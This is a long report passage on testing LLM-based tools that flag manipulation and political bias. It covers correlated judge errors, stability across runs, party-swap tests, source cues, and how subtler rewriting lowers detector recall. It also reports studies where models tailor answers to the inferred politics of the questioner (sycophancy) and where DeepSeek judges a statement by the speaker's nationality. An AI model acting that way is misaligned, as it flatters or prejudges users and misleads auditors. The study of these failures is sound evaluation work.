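For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation (ρ) was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Their average accuracy was 92%. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, but the three models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

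Using strong models from different providers did not reduce the correlation between their errors, which was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Weak models make different mistakes from strong ones, partly because they make so many. Adding five weaker open models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the strong trio's 93.3%.

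Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), o3-mini's answers differed from the human label on 35 texts and GPT-4o's on 31, including 20 of the same texts. A review found that the human label was wrong in 10 of o3-mini's cases and 13 of GPT-4o's. Hossain and colleagues checked for this problem by deliberately corrupting up to 10% of their labels, which barely changed the correlation. But they tested models that were wrong more than a third of the time. For models that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few bad labels in every hundred could account for much of the overlap.

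*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a more reliable answer key, with 100 human labels per item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their combined votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On a second collection, the best model scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%.

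In that test, the nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they all gave the same answer, well above the panel's overall 72%, so unanimity was still informative. Independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

In a test on hate speech, language models were barely more accurate when three of them agreed than when used singly. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, tested panels of three models on 171 Korean comments that required cultural knowledge. One panel mixed GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5, and the other three each used three copies of one of those models. Single models were right 71% to 74% of the time on average, and panels were right 72% to 75% of the time when all three members agreed. Agreement raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, and it did not help the mixed panel at all.

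One likely reason is that models can lack the same background knowledge. On a separate set of 12 comments, three copies of GPT-4o averaged 67% without notes on the Korean references and 92% with them. That sample is tiny, but the same problem applies to the Harwick article, where giving one model the county report would help more than adding another 99 models without it.

### Stability across runs, prompts and versions

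A single model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Testers usually set it to zero, but can't always. Chou and colleagues found that Microsoft's service did not support the temperature setting and Google's did not support a fixed random seed, another way of making results repeatable.

In the Korean test, three copies of GPT-4o all agreed on 84% of the comments, and the mixed panel all agreed on 78%. Much of the apparent disagreement between models may therefore be variation that a single model would show between runs. A tester can measure this variation by running the same few hundred passages through one model five times, without changing anything, and reporting the share of passages whose verdict changes. The tester should also report that share for only the passages flagged in at least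 one run, because the many passages that are never flagged make any tool look stable.

**Reworded prompts.** Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of the policy Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 saw, and report that 95% to 96% of verdicts on random posts stayed the same. That means 40 to 50 verdicts changed per 1,000 posts, more than the 27 posts that people judged harmful. Those prompts differed in content, so rewording alone might change fewer verdicts. In the political science tasks, Nakamura and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt affected most models more on texts that people also disagreed about.

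To check whether wording affects a model's verdicts, a tester can write five versions of the instructions that keep every definition and exception but change the phrasing and order. The tester then runs one version repeatedly and compares how often verdicts change between versions and between repeated runs. If rewording changes 9% of verdicts and repetition changes 8%, the wording has little effect.

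None of these studies followed one tool through an update of its underlying model, so buyers have to test this themselves. They need a fixed set of passages and a saved copy of the old model's verdicts, since the provider may retire the old model. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 100 of 2,000 sentences, with only 60 in common. The flagging rate is still 5%, but 80 verdicts have changed, 40 in each direction. If two runs of the old version differed on only 20 sentences, the update probably caused most of the change. Human judges should then read the 80 sentences without knowing which version flagged which.

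A tool that publishes percentages over time should also record the model version and instructions used to produce each one. Otherwise, a newspaper could appear to become more manipulative only because a supplier updated its model.

### Using a panel and handling split verdicts

A panel is worth paying for if it beats its best member on passages labelled by people. Vendors may prefer to compare it with the average member, but that test is too easy. A panel made from one model playing several political personas should be tested against its best member too. Elaborate voting schemes are unlikely to fix a poor panel. The methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted sample to choose the voting rule. When they did this for eight collections of factual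 claims, the result was a simple majority vote every time.

The case for requiring unanimity is strongest for public tools, because false alarms harm them most. Suppose three models each have the error rates that Sharma and colleagues found for GPT-4o on news, which give a precision of 19% when one sentence in ten should be flagged. Requiring all three to agree before flagging a sentence would raise precision to about 50% if their verdicts were independent, but lower recall from 94% to 83%. If the models always gave the same verdicts, precision would stay at 19%. A buyer could test a particular set of models on a few hundred labelled sentences to see roughly where it falls between those figures.

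Panels of models are also good at finding contested texts. The 13 models that Nakamura and colleagues tested were nearly unanimous on texts where the human coders agreed. Where the coders disagreed, the models disagreed about three times as much, roughly as if two of the 13 had dissented. A split among the models is therefore a reason to check the passage and the definition before deciding that some of the models are wrong.

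People do not always resolve model disagreements easily. Two of the researchers on the Bluesky study reviewed the posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed, and their agreement on which model had decided better was low (kappa 0.27). When one model had labelled a post rude and the other harmless, the two researchers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. In the Korean test, three non-native speakers, voting with the help of background notes, were right on 21 (75%) of the 28 comments that had split the GPT-4o panel. Park and colleagues compare this with 43% for GPT-4o, but that was the worst of its three runs, and the best reached 61%.

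In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions on Reddit and found that about one in seven belonged to a case that moderators disputed. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who stepped in had served 51 days longer on average, so experience may help moderators judge such cases. But the difference is small, and it may partly reflect seniority, because the study treats the last decision as correct. Language models did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones.

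When the verdict is split, the safest default for a public tool is to withhold the flag until at least two people have reviewed the passage separately. If many splits involve the same rule, the editors should rewrite it and run the passages again, because more votes, from people or models, can't fix a bad definition. "Emotive rhetoric", one of the 14 political science concepts, was defined so poorly that the three coders' agreement on it was −0.02, no better than chance.

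A tool that reports totals can show the uncertainty as a range, as Nakamura and colleagues propose for ambiguous texts. If all the models flag 6 of an article's 40 sentences and split on another 4, the tool can report that 15% to 25% of the sentences are flagged.

Reviewing only the items on which models disagree would miss every error they all share. In Kohli's test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them. People therefore also need to check a random sample of unanimous verdicts, including passages that no model flagged.

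## Testing whether politics or the named source changes the verdict

A tool with a low overall error rate can still make most of its errors about one political party. Precision, recall and agreement between models don't show this, because they don't separate errors by party.

A model might flag the Harwick mayor's remark that closing the library is "a betrayal of every child in this town" more readily if the article calls the mayor a Republican than if it says Democrat. That would be the effect of a source cue, which is information about who wrote, said or published a text. Or the model might flag heated appeals to save public services more readily than equally heated appeals to cut taxes, whoever makes them. Or the operator might have instructed the model to read the news as a progressive or a conservative would. A tester who only counts the flags on each party's texts can't tell these three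 causes apart, but they need different remedies. For example, hiding the mayor's party won't help if the bias is in the definitions.

### Changing only the source

Researchers isolate the effect of a named source by keeping the text fixed and changing only its stated author. Germani and Spitale (2025) used this method in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions. The prompt named no author in one condition, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, or to a language model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

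When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered the ratings of all four models. Across all topics, DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points. On international politics, ratings fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's 4.5-point drop was not statistically significant.

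One example suggests why. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the prompt attributed it to "a person", and at 0% when the named source was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model had rated how well the opinion fitted the speaker rather than how well the statement argued for it. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's and Mistral's agreement scores were about one point higher for statements attributed to a Chinese author, so a Chinese attribution doesn't always lower the score.

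Agreeing with an opinion is a different task from finding manipulation, and these models are now old. But a flagging model given an article's byline could make the same mistake, for example by marking a dissident's statement as deceptive because the dissident's government holds the opposite view.

In a test with fallacies, information about who wrote a comment affected people more than models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 American adults comments from CoCoLoFa, the collection Singh and colleagues also used. They told some participants that a human had written the comments, others that an AI had, and others that the two had written them together. A control group was told nothing about authorship. Participants rated the logic of each comment on a five-point scale.

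Participants rated sound comments similarly whatever the label. Their ratings of fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label and 2.53 with the AI label, but 3.35 when they believed a human had written the comments. When GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated comments with the same labels, their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

Stable ratings aren't necessarily good ones, since a model that gave every comment a 3 would be perfectly stable. On average, Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points higher and Claude 0.66. People who saw no label rated them about 1.4 points higher, a wider gap than any of the models showed. Nahar and colleagues also deliberately chose politically neutral topics, and their labels concerned AI authorship, so a model could ignore those labels and still treat a Republican senator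 differently from a Democratic one.

Naming the source can also bring a model's answer closer to the accepted one. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, had GPT-4o and two smaller models classify YouTube videos and news articles as liberal, neutral or conservative. Each prompt gave the title alone, or the title with the source, a description or both. Adding the source sometimes changed the model's label to match the source's politics. This helps when an item is typical of its source and the title reveals little about its politics, but it introduced bias when the politics of the content differed from those of the source.

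The YouTube part of this test favours models that use the channel name. Its correct answers came from an earlier dataset that estimates a video's slant from the politics of the Twitter users who share it, not from its content. People probably share videos partly because of who made them, so the channel name would help a model predict the answer even if it revealed nothing about the video's argument.

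### When the source is evidence

Whether a model should use the source depends on what its label asserts. Whether a phrase is loaded language depends only on its wording, so the byline should make no difference. But identifying concealed interests can require knowing the source. The insurance assistant's advice looks ordinary until the reader learns that the site earns a commission. Knowing that an article comes from a spoof site can also prevent a false alarm.

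Reputation is harder to deal with. Suppose that 20% of party A's posts and 10% of party B's are manipulative, and that a passage contains wording four times as common in manipulative posts as in fair ones. The odds that the passage is manipulative are the party's odds multiplied by four:

party A: (0.20 / 0.80) × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%

party B: (0.10 / 0.90) × 4 = 0.44, or a probability of 31%

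A tool with a threshold of 40% would flag these words from party A but not from party B. If the 20% and 10% are right, it will make better guesses on average than a tool that ignores the party. But it will also flag a fair writer in party A because of what the writer's colleagues do. And if the 20% comes from the tool's own past flags, an early bias against party A will keep producing flags that seem to confirm it.

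An analyst choosing which posts to read first may reasonably accept this, but the editors of a public tool shouldn't, because readers will take the flag as a judgement on the text itself. A workable rule is to give the model facts about the particular text, such as who paid for it, and to withhold the author's party, nationality and record. If the editors want a different rule, they should write it into the definition so that readers can see it.

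### The swap test

A swap test changes only the party, person or source named in a text and checks whether the verdict changes. The largest one described here comes from *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025). The researchers inserted 1,319 politicians' names into 450 political sentences and had seven models classify the sentiment towards the named politician in six languages. They measured inconsistency with an entropy-based statistic, which is zero when a sentence gets the same answer whichever name is inserted and rises as the answers become more varied.

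The models' answers changed with the politician's name, and tended to be more positive for the left and more negative for the far right. The bias was stronger in Western languages, and larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Replacing the real names with plausible fictional ones made the classifications more reliable, but not fully reliable.

Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a sentence like "She will run the country the way she ran the city" is praise or criticism depending on who she is. Sentiment is not the same as manipulation, but a model that rates the same sentence as more hostile when it names a particular politician may also be more likely to label it a smear.

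For a flagging model, the tester can write 200 short texts in two versions that differ only in the party they name. These results are invented:

| | Flagged with party B named | Not flagged with party B named | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged with party A named | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Not flagged with party A named | 12 | 118 | 130 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

The model flags 35% of the texts when they name party A and 26% when they name party B, a gap of 9 points. In 158 pairs the verdict is the same either way, so those pairs reveal nothing about which party the model treats more harshly. The evidence is in the other 42. The model flagged 30 of them only with party A named and 12 only with party B named. If the party made no difference, those 42 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

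(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value as high as 7.7 less than one time in a hundred, so the model is very probably harsher when the text names party A. The size of the gap is less certain, because its 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way.

The tester should report the number of changed verdicts as well as the gap. If the 42 pairs had split 21 to 21, the gap and the McNemar statistic would both be zero, even though the verdict changed in a fifth of the pairs. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which the tester can measure by running the party A version twice.

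A poorly chosen swap can change the verdict for reasons other than bias. Changing "Democrats" to "Republicans" in a sentence about who passed the Affordable Care Act makes the sentence false, and a model could be right to treat the false version differently. Using invented politicians and local disputes avoids this problem. Each party also needs several names, or the test may measure only the model's response to one of them. A set of 200 texts built from ten templates provides much less evidence than 200 texts written separately.

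The party can appear as the speaker, the target or the publisher, and the tester should swap the party in each role separately. A model that flags criticism *by* party A more readily has the opposite bias from one that flags criticism *of* party A more readily, but a test that mixes the two roles could miss both biases.

A swap test shows that the verdict depends on the party named, but not which verdict is right. If the 30 texts flagged only when party A is named are fair, the model is wrongly flagging texts that name party A. If they are manipulative, it is missing manipulation when party B is named. Human judges can settle this by reading the texts with the party's name removed.

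### The political side of the content

A slanted definition can pass every swap test. For example, the label that Stähelin and colleagues use for anti-globalist framing covers criticism of NATO. A model that applied it would flag the criticism whichever politician made it, so swapping names would not reveal the slant. The flags would still fall mainly on people who hold one set of views.

Detecting this kind of bias requires comparing errors on texts from different political sides. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which models rate political slant rather than manipulation. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models classify news articles on five topics as left, right or centre, then compared how many errors went in each direction. Positive scores below mean more rightward errors, negative scores mean more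 leftward ones, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Topic | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Elections | 0.48* | 0.15* | 0.20* | 0.23* |
| Race and racism | −0.09 | −0.61* | −0.49* | −0.52* |
| Immigration | 0.23* | −0.12* | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| LGBT issues | 0.27* | −0.21* | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Abortion | 0.20 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.10 |

All four models erred rightward on elections, and three erred leftward on race. GPT and Gemini erred in opposite directions on immigration and on LGBT issues. One overall score for each model would have hidden most of this. The abortion results may look balanced mainly because only 251 articles covered that topic, compared with 4,232 on elections.

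The way Zhang and colleagues define direction also affects the scores. They count an error as rightward if the model calls a left or centre article "right", and as leftward if it calls a right article "left" or "centre". Under that definition, a left article that the model calls "centre" doesn't count. A model that called 30 of 100 left articles and 30 of 100 right articles "centre", and made no other mistakes, would score 30 leftward errors and none rightward, even though it treated the two sides identically. Gemini was the model most likely to call articles "centre", particularly on race and LGBT issues, which may explain much of its −0.61.

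A wider comparison found the same tendency to choose "centre". In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 12,000 articles, divided equally among left, centre and right according to labels from AllSides, which rates the politics of American news. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it matched the label on only 48% of articles, where guessing would match 33%. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.22. All the commercial models called too many articles "centre". A model that does this can look neutral if its errors are only counted by side, even though it misses much of the slant.

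Neither study can establish a model's politics from the direction of its errors. Kennedy and colleagues attribute a left-wing bias to Llama 3.1 because it placed articles further right than AllSides did. Zhang and colleagues place Gemini closer to the right because it was best at recognising right-leaning articles. But a left-leaning model might also recognise those articles well if they stood out from what it treated as normal. The errors matter more to a buyer than any theory about the model's ideology.

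Kennedy and colleagues also had the models write summaries with a left or right slant, which Gemini 3 Pro then classified. Gemini recognised the slant in 89% of GPT-5's left-wing summaries and 61% of its right-wing ones. The study can't show whether GPT-5 wrote milder right-wing summaries or Gemini was worse at recognising a right-wing slant. A tester who has a model write matching left-wing and right-wing texts could therefore end up with stronger rhetoric on one side, so people from both sides should check that the texts match.

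### The Media Bias Detector

The Media Bias Detector, a public website built mainly by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, uses GPT-4o to rate the tone and political lean of articles from prominent publishers. The team acknowledged in *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) that the model associates some topics with a party whatever the article argues. It links climate change and women's health care with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans. A progressive article about prison reform could therefore get a more Republican rating than its argument deserves.

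Wang and colleagues respond by relying on relative ratings, especially for articles about the same event. This works when the bias affects both articles equally. If the model shifts its rating of every crime story one point towards the Republicans, the ratings of two publishers' reports on the same trial both shift by a point, so the difference between them stays the same. But the method is weaker for averages over everything a publisher prints. If crime makes up 40% of one publisher's articles and 10% of another's, the averages shift by 0.4 and 0.1 points. The website would then show a 0.3-point gap caused by how often each publisher covers crime, not by how it writes about it.

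*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026), the fuller account of the system, describes further precautions. The model rates each article without being told the publisher, which removes the most obvious cue to its source. It writes an analysis before giving a lean score from −5 to +5. When the researchers ran the same prompt five times on 50 articles, 35 of them received the same lean score in all five runs. The model's ratings also agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

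Haider and colleagues still say they can't rule out that the model and the human raters are both biased, so they publish ratings that users can compare, not "bias scores" for articles or publishers. They also don't rate the lean of single sentences, because those ratings didn't appear reliable. Flagging models usually work on sentences or phrases, where judgments of lean may be unreliable too. A tester may therefore need to judge political lean from the whole article and then compare flag rates across articles.

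Wang and colleagues surveyed 150 news consumers about what would increase their trust in the tool. One of the most frequent requests was for information about the political leanings of the team that built it.

### Similar overall scores, unequal errors

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a large study of American television news, found that models with different reported politics gave similar ratings. Five models and three trained research assistants scored the same 250 news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The GPT, Gemini and Grok models matched the human scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.82 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, although earlier work had described GPT models as left-leaning, Gemini as more centrist and Grok as conservative. The other two, the open models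 Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1, had an R² of about 0.75.

Grok gave more extreme scores than GPT-4o at both ends of the scale, and Gemini gave scores closer to the centre, but the models ranked the programmes in much the same order. The study's main findings, including that Fox News was further from neutral than MSNBC, held with every model.

These results look much better than those of Kennedy and colleagues, probably because the task was easier. Partisan cable hosts are easier to place than news articles, and the research assistants had judged exactly what the models judged. So a model's reported ideology doesn't necessarily distort its ratings of openly partisan material. But as Dutta and colleagues note, all five models could share a bias with the human raters.

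Close agreement on overall scores can also hide unequal errors on particular kinds of rhetoric. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o mark several kinds in the same 250 segments, and compared its marks with the majority view of the research assistants. These are its recall figures, grouped by the party that the rhetoric helps:

| Rhetoric | Helps Republicans | Helps Democrats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Negative sentiment towards the other party's views | 74.7% | 61.1% |
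| Reinforcement of the party's own views | 78.7% | 61.8% |
| Blame for the other party | 82.1% | 76.1% |

GPT-4o missed more of the rhetoric that helped Democrats in all three rows. The sample is small, and the rows overlap because one segment can contain all three kinds. Still, gaps of 14 and 17 points are large enough to affect a comparison between broadcasters.

In the study's published totals, 61.6% of Fox News segments were flagged for negative sentiment towards Democrats and 52.5% of MSNBC segments for negative sentiment towards Republicans. The true share can be estimated by multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall. GPT-4o's precision was 88.6% for rhetoric against Democrats and 83.3% for rhetoric against Republicans. After adjusting for both precision and recall, the estimates are about 73% for Fox and 72% for MSNBC, which nearly closes the 9-point gap.

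This correction is rough because it assumes that the error rates from 250 selected segments apply to both stations, and because the published totals came from smaller networks trained to imitate GPT-4o. It also does not change the study's overall partisanship scores. But anyone who uses flag counts to rank broadcasters should first check recall separately for each side.

### Equal flag rates and fairness

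A vendor can't prove that its tool is politically neutral by showing that it flags 15% of each party's posts, because one party may publish more manipulative posts than the other. Suppose each party publishes 1,000 posts, of which 200 from party A and 100 from party B are manipulative. A perfect tool would flag 20% of party A's posts and 10% of party B's.

Suppose a tool flags 150 posts from each party. For party A, all 150 flags are correct, but the tool misses 50 manipulative posts. For party B, it catches all 100 manipulative posts but wrongly flags 50 fair ones. The flag rates are equal, but every false alarm falls on party B and every miss benefits party A. Equal flag rates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

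Comparing error rates is better, though it can't make everything equal either. Suppose the tool has the same recall (80%) and the same false-positive rate (5%) for both parties:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manipulative posts | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 40 | 45 |
| Precision | 80% | 64% |

A fair post has the same chance of being wrongly flagged whichever party wrote it. But 36% of the flags on party B's posts are wrong, compared with 20% of those on party A's. The developer could raise the threshold for party B until the share of wrong flags was equal, but the tool would then require stronger evidence to flag party B's posts than party A's. As long as the tool makes errors and the parties differ in how often they manipulate, some measure of its accuracy will be unequal.

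The vendor of a public tool should probably prioritize equal false-positive rates, because they protect fair writers on each side equally. It should still publish recall and precision for each party, so that critics can see the trade-offs.

All of these figures depend on someone deciding which posts are manipulative. If the judges all come from one political side, their bias can make a slanted tool look fair. A tester should recruit judges from both sides, hide party names where possible, and report the results separately for each group, because averaging their labels would hide any disagreement over whether the tool is biased.

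### Political viewpoints in the instructions

An operator can also change a model's verdicts by giving it a political point of view. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested this on hate speech and other harmful content, not manipulation. They gave six models 200,000 personas (invented character descriptions) and had the models answer the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about economic and social views, as each persona. They then selected the personas with the most extreme answers and had the models classify posts and memes as harmful or harmless while playing those personas.

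The personas barely changed overall accuracy, but they did change how readily the models called content harmful. Personas agreed more with others on the same political side and less with those on the other side, especially in larger models. On a task about political targets, the personas also tended to defend their own side's perspective.

Accuracy can stay the same while the errors move from one side to the other. Suppose a test set contains 100 manipulative posts from the left and 100 from the right. With a conservative persona, a model catches 80 of the left's posts and 60 of the right's. With a progressive persona, it catches 60 of the left's and 80 of the right's. Overall recall is 70% both times, so a vendor that reported only that figure could truthfully say the persona made no difference to it.

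An instruction such as "you are an expert on far-right disinformation" might have an effect similar to that of a persona written as deliberate propaganda, even if its author only wanted the model to be knowledgeable. A tester can check by deleting the instruction and running the same texts again.

The model may also respond to the politics of the person it is talking to. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) studied this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, where sycophancy means adapting answers to what the user seems to want. They gave six models political questionnaires of the kind researchers use to measure bias and collected 30,990 responses, keeping the questions the same and changing only how the person asking described themselves.

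When the models were told nothing about the person asking, their responses were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan survey questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On the study's main measure of distance from each party's answers, the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one.

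Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat the usual test as coming from someone on the left. When they asked models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. In another test, models guessed which answer the questioner wanted to hear. They chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the questioner was not described, and 87% of the time when the questioner was identified as progressive. If this interpretation is right, a standard bias audit would partly measure the model's leaning and partly its guess about the auditor.

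The large shift is convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. The conservative prompt began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could take as a request to answer *as* a conservative Republican. The answers were also mostly on the left already, so they had less room to shift that way. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right, which fits their account. But there were only six models, and if they all ended up in a similar place, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest right anyway.

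These were opinion questions. The effect on flags could be much smaller, because a model has less freedom when applying definitions to a fixed text than when giving its views. A tester can check this easily by running the 200 swap pairs through the finished product three times: once with no information about the reader, once for a reader described as conservative, and once for a reader described as progressive. If the product stores readers' histories or preferences, the test should use realistic accounts as well as blank ones. A model that treats both parties alike for an anonymous auditor might still flag party A more often for readers who dislike it.

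## Testing whether writers can avoid being flagged

A tool that treats both parties alike may still miss more manipulation by practised writers than by unpractised ones. A flagging model relies on signs such as frightening words, insults and false choices, and a writer can change those signs without changing what readers believe. The water company that left June's failed test out of its notice misled people without using any emotive words.

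In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether the persuader was a person or an AI. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer distinguish the AI's advantage from zero. This suggests that a text could lose its loaded language and keep much of its influence. It isn't evidence of manipulation, because facts often persuade people honestly.

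### The Persuaficial benchmark

The largest test of this problem covers persuasion in general, not only manipulation. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) compared human-written persuasion with about 65,000 texts from their new benchmark, Persuaficial. They started from human-written news in six languages, along with English posts by diplomats and English arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Most samples contained 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive texts.

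Four models then produced four versions of each persuasive text: a paraphrase, a version with subtler persuasion, a version with stronger persuasion, and an open-ended version written from a neutral one-sentence summary. The same four models also acted as detectors, with instructions but no examples. Each cell below lists a detector's F1 scores on human-written, subtle and open-ended texts, in that order.

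| Texts | GPT-4.1 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English, news | 0.74 / 0.40 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.46 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.65 / 0.81 |
| English, diplomats | 0.76 / 0.50 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.63 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.67 / 0.77 |
| English, Reddit | 0.62 / 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.63 / 0.68 |
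| German | 0.72 / 0.44 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.44 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.67 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.69 / 0.86 |
| French | 0.75 / 0.43 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.45 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.66 / 0.88 | 0.78 / 0.68 / 0.84 |
| Italian | 0.75 / 0.42 / 0.92 | 0.76 / 0.43 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.68 / 0.84 |
| Polish | 0.73 / 0.46 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.50 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.70 / 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.72 / 0.44 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.43 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.61 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.68 / 0.80 |

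Compared with human-written texts, every detector in every language did worse on subtle texts and better on open-ended ones. Strengthened persuasion was also easier to detect, while paraphrasing changed little. Across the three English collections, F1 fell by an average of 20% for subtle texts and 0.7% for paraphrases, and rose by 5% for strengthened texts and 10% for open-ended ones.

The non-persuasive texts stayed the same throughout, so a detector's false alarms stayed the same too, and any change in F1 came from recall. That makes it possible to work backwards from the published scores. With 500 persuasive texts:

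F1 = 2 × texts caught / (texts caught + false alarms + 500)

On English news, GPT-4.1 Mini had an identical F1 of 0.8969 on the open-ended texts of three different models, which suggests that it caught all 500 each time. If so, it raised 115 false alarms. Putting 115 into the formula gives its recall on the other versions, and the same method works for the other detectors:

| Detector, English news | False-positive rate | Recall, human-written | Recall, subtle |
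|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 31% of the subtle texts and 23% of the texts with no persuasion, so it barely distinguished between them. Gemini flagged far more of the subtle texts but also nearly half of the non-persuasive ones, so a buyer who looked only at recall would overrate it.

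The Reddit scores are a poor measure of evasion because the detectors hardly worked there to begin with. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67, about what Gemini scored. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 81% of the persuasive human posts and 80% of the others. People on that forum are all trying to persuade someone, so the "non-persuasive" posts may be failed attempts at persuasion.

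Modzelewski and colleagues had two annotators check 400 generated English texts, and both judged 88.2% of them faithful to the source, persuasive and consistent with the instructions. But a text counted as persuasive if it contained any of six broad kinds of persuasion, and nobody measured whether the subtle versions still influenced readers. If a rewrite removed most of the persuasion, a detector may have been right to stop flagging it.

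The prompt also told detectors to be "very conservative" and to answer no when unsure, which probably lowered recall most on the subtle texts. The models tested were older, and a newer or fine-tuned detector might lose less recall. Still, the drop is large enough that vendors should have to test for it.

### Signals outside the text

A tool that analyses only text relies entirely on material the writer controls. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared text with account data for a different task, detecting automated Twitter accounts. One classifier used 12 surface features of posts and profile descriptions, such as their length. Another used 24 features of the account, such as its age, its followers and how complete its profile was.

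Katyal altered the bots' posts to look more like human ones and measured the effect on each classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human. The content classifier's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.79, while the account classifier's stayed at 0.98.

The 0.98 score couldn't have fallen, because rewriting a post changes none of the account features. Account history worked much better than wording even before the rewriting, which is more informative. An account's age is also harder to change than the wording of its posts, although people can buy old accounts. The test used 2,432 accounts from 2017–18, when a verified badge was strong evidence of a human, and Katyal simulated the rewriting without a language model. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do.

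Account behaviour can't replace a flagging model, because details such as an account's age don't show whether its posts are misleading. Behaviour is better evidence of a coordinated campaign than of manipulation in a single text, so a public tool should report it separately from the text's manipulation score. Including it in the score would mean judging writers by their record, which is also the problem with letting a model use a party's reputation.

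Giving the tool source documents helps more, because it can then compare a text's claims with the study itself and catch misreporting even when the writer uses a calmer tone. Hidden aims are harder to find this way. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) points out that studies of persuasion and of AI-written text both lack access to what an operator asked a model to produce.

### Adaptation without intent to deceive

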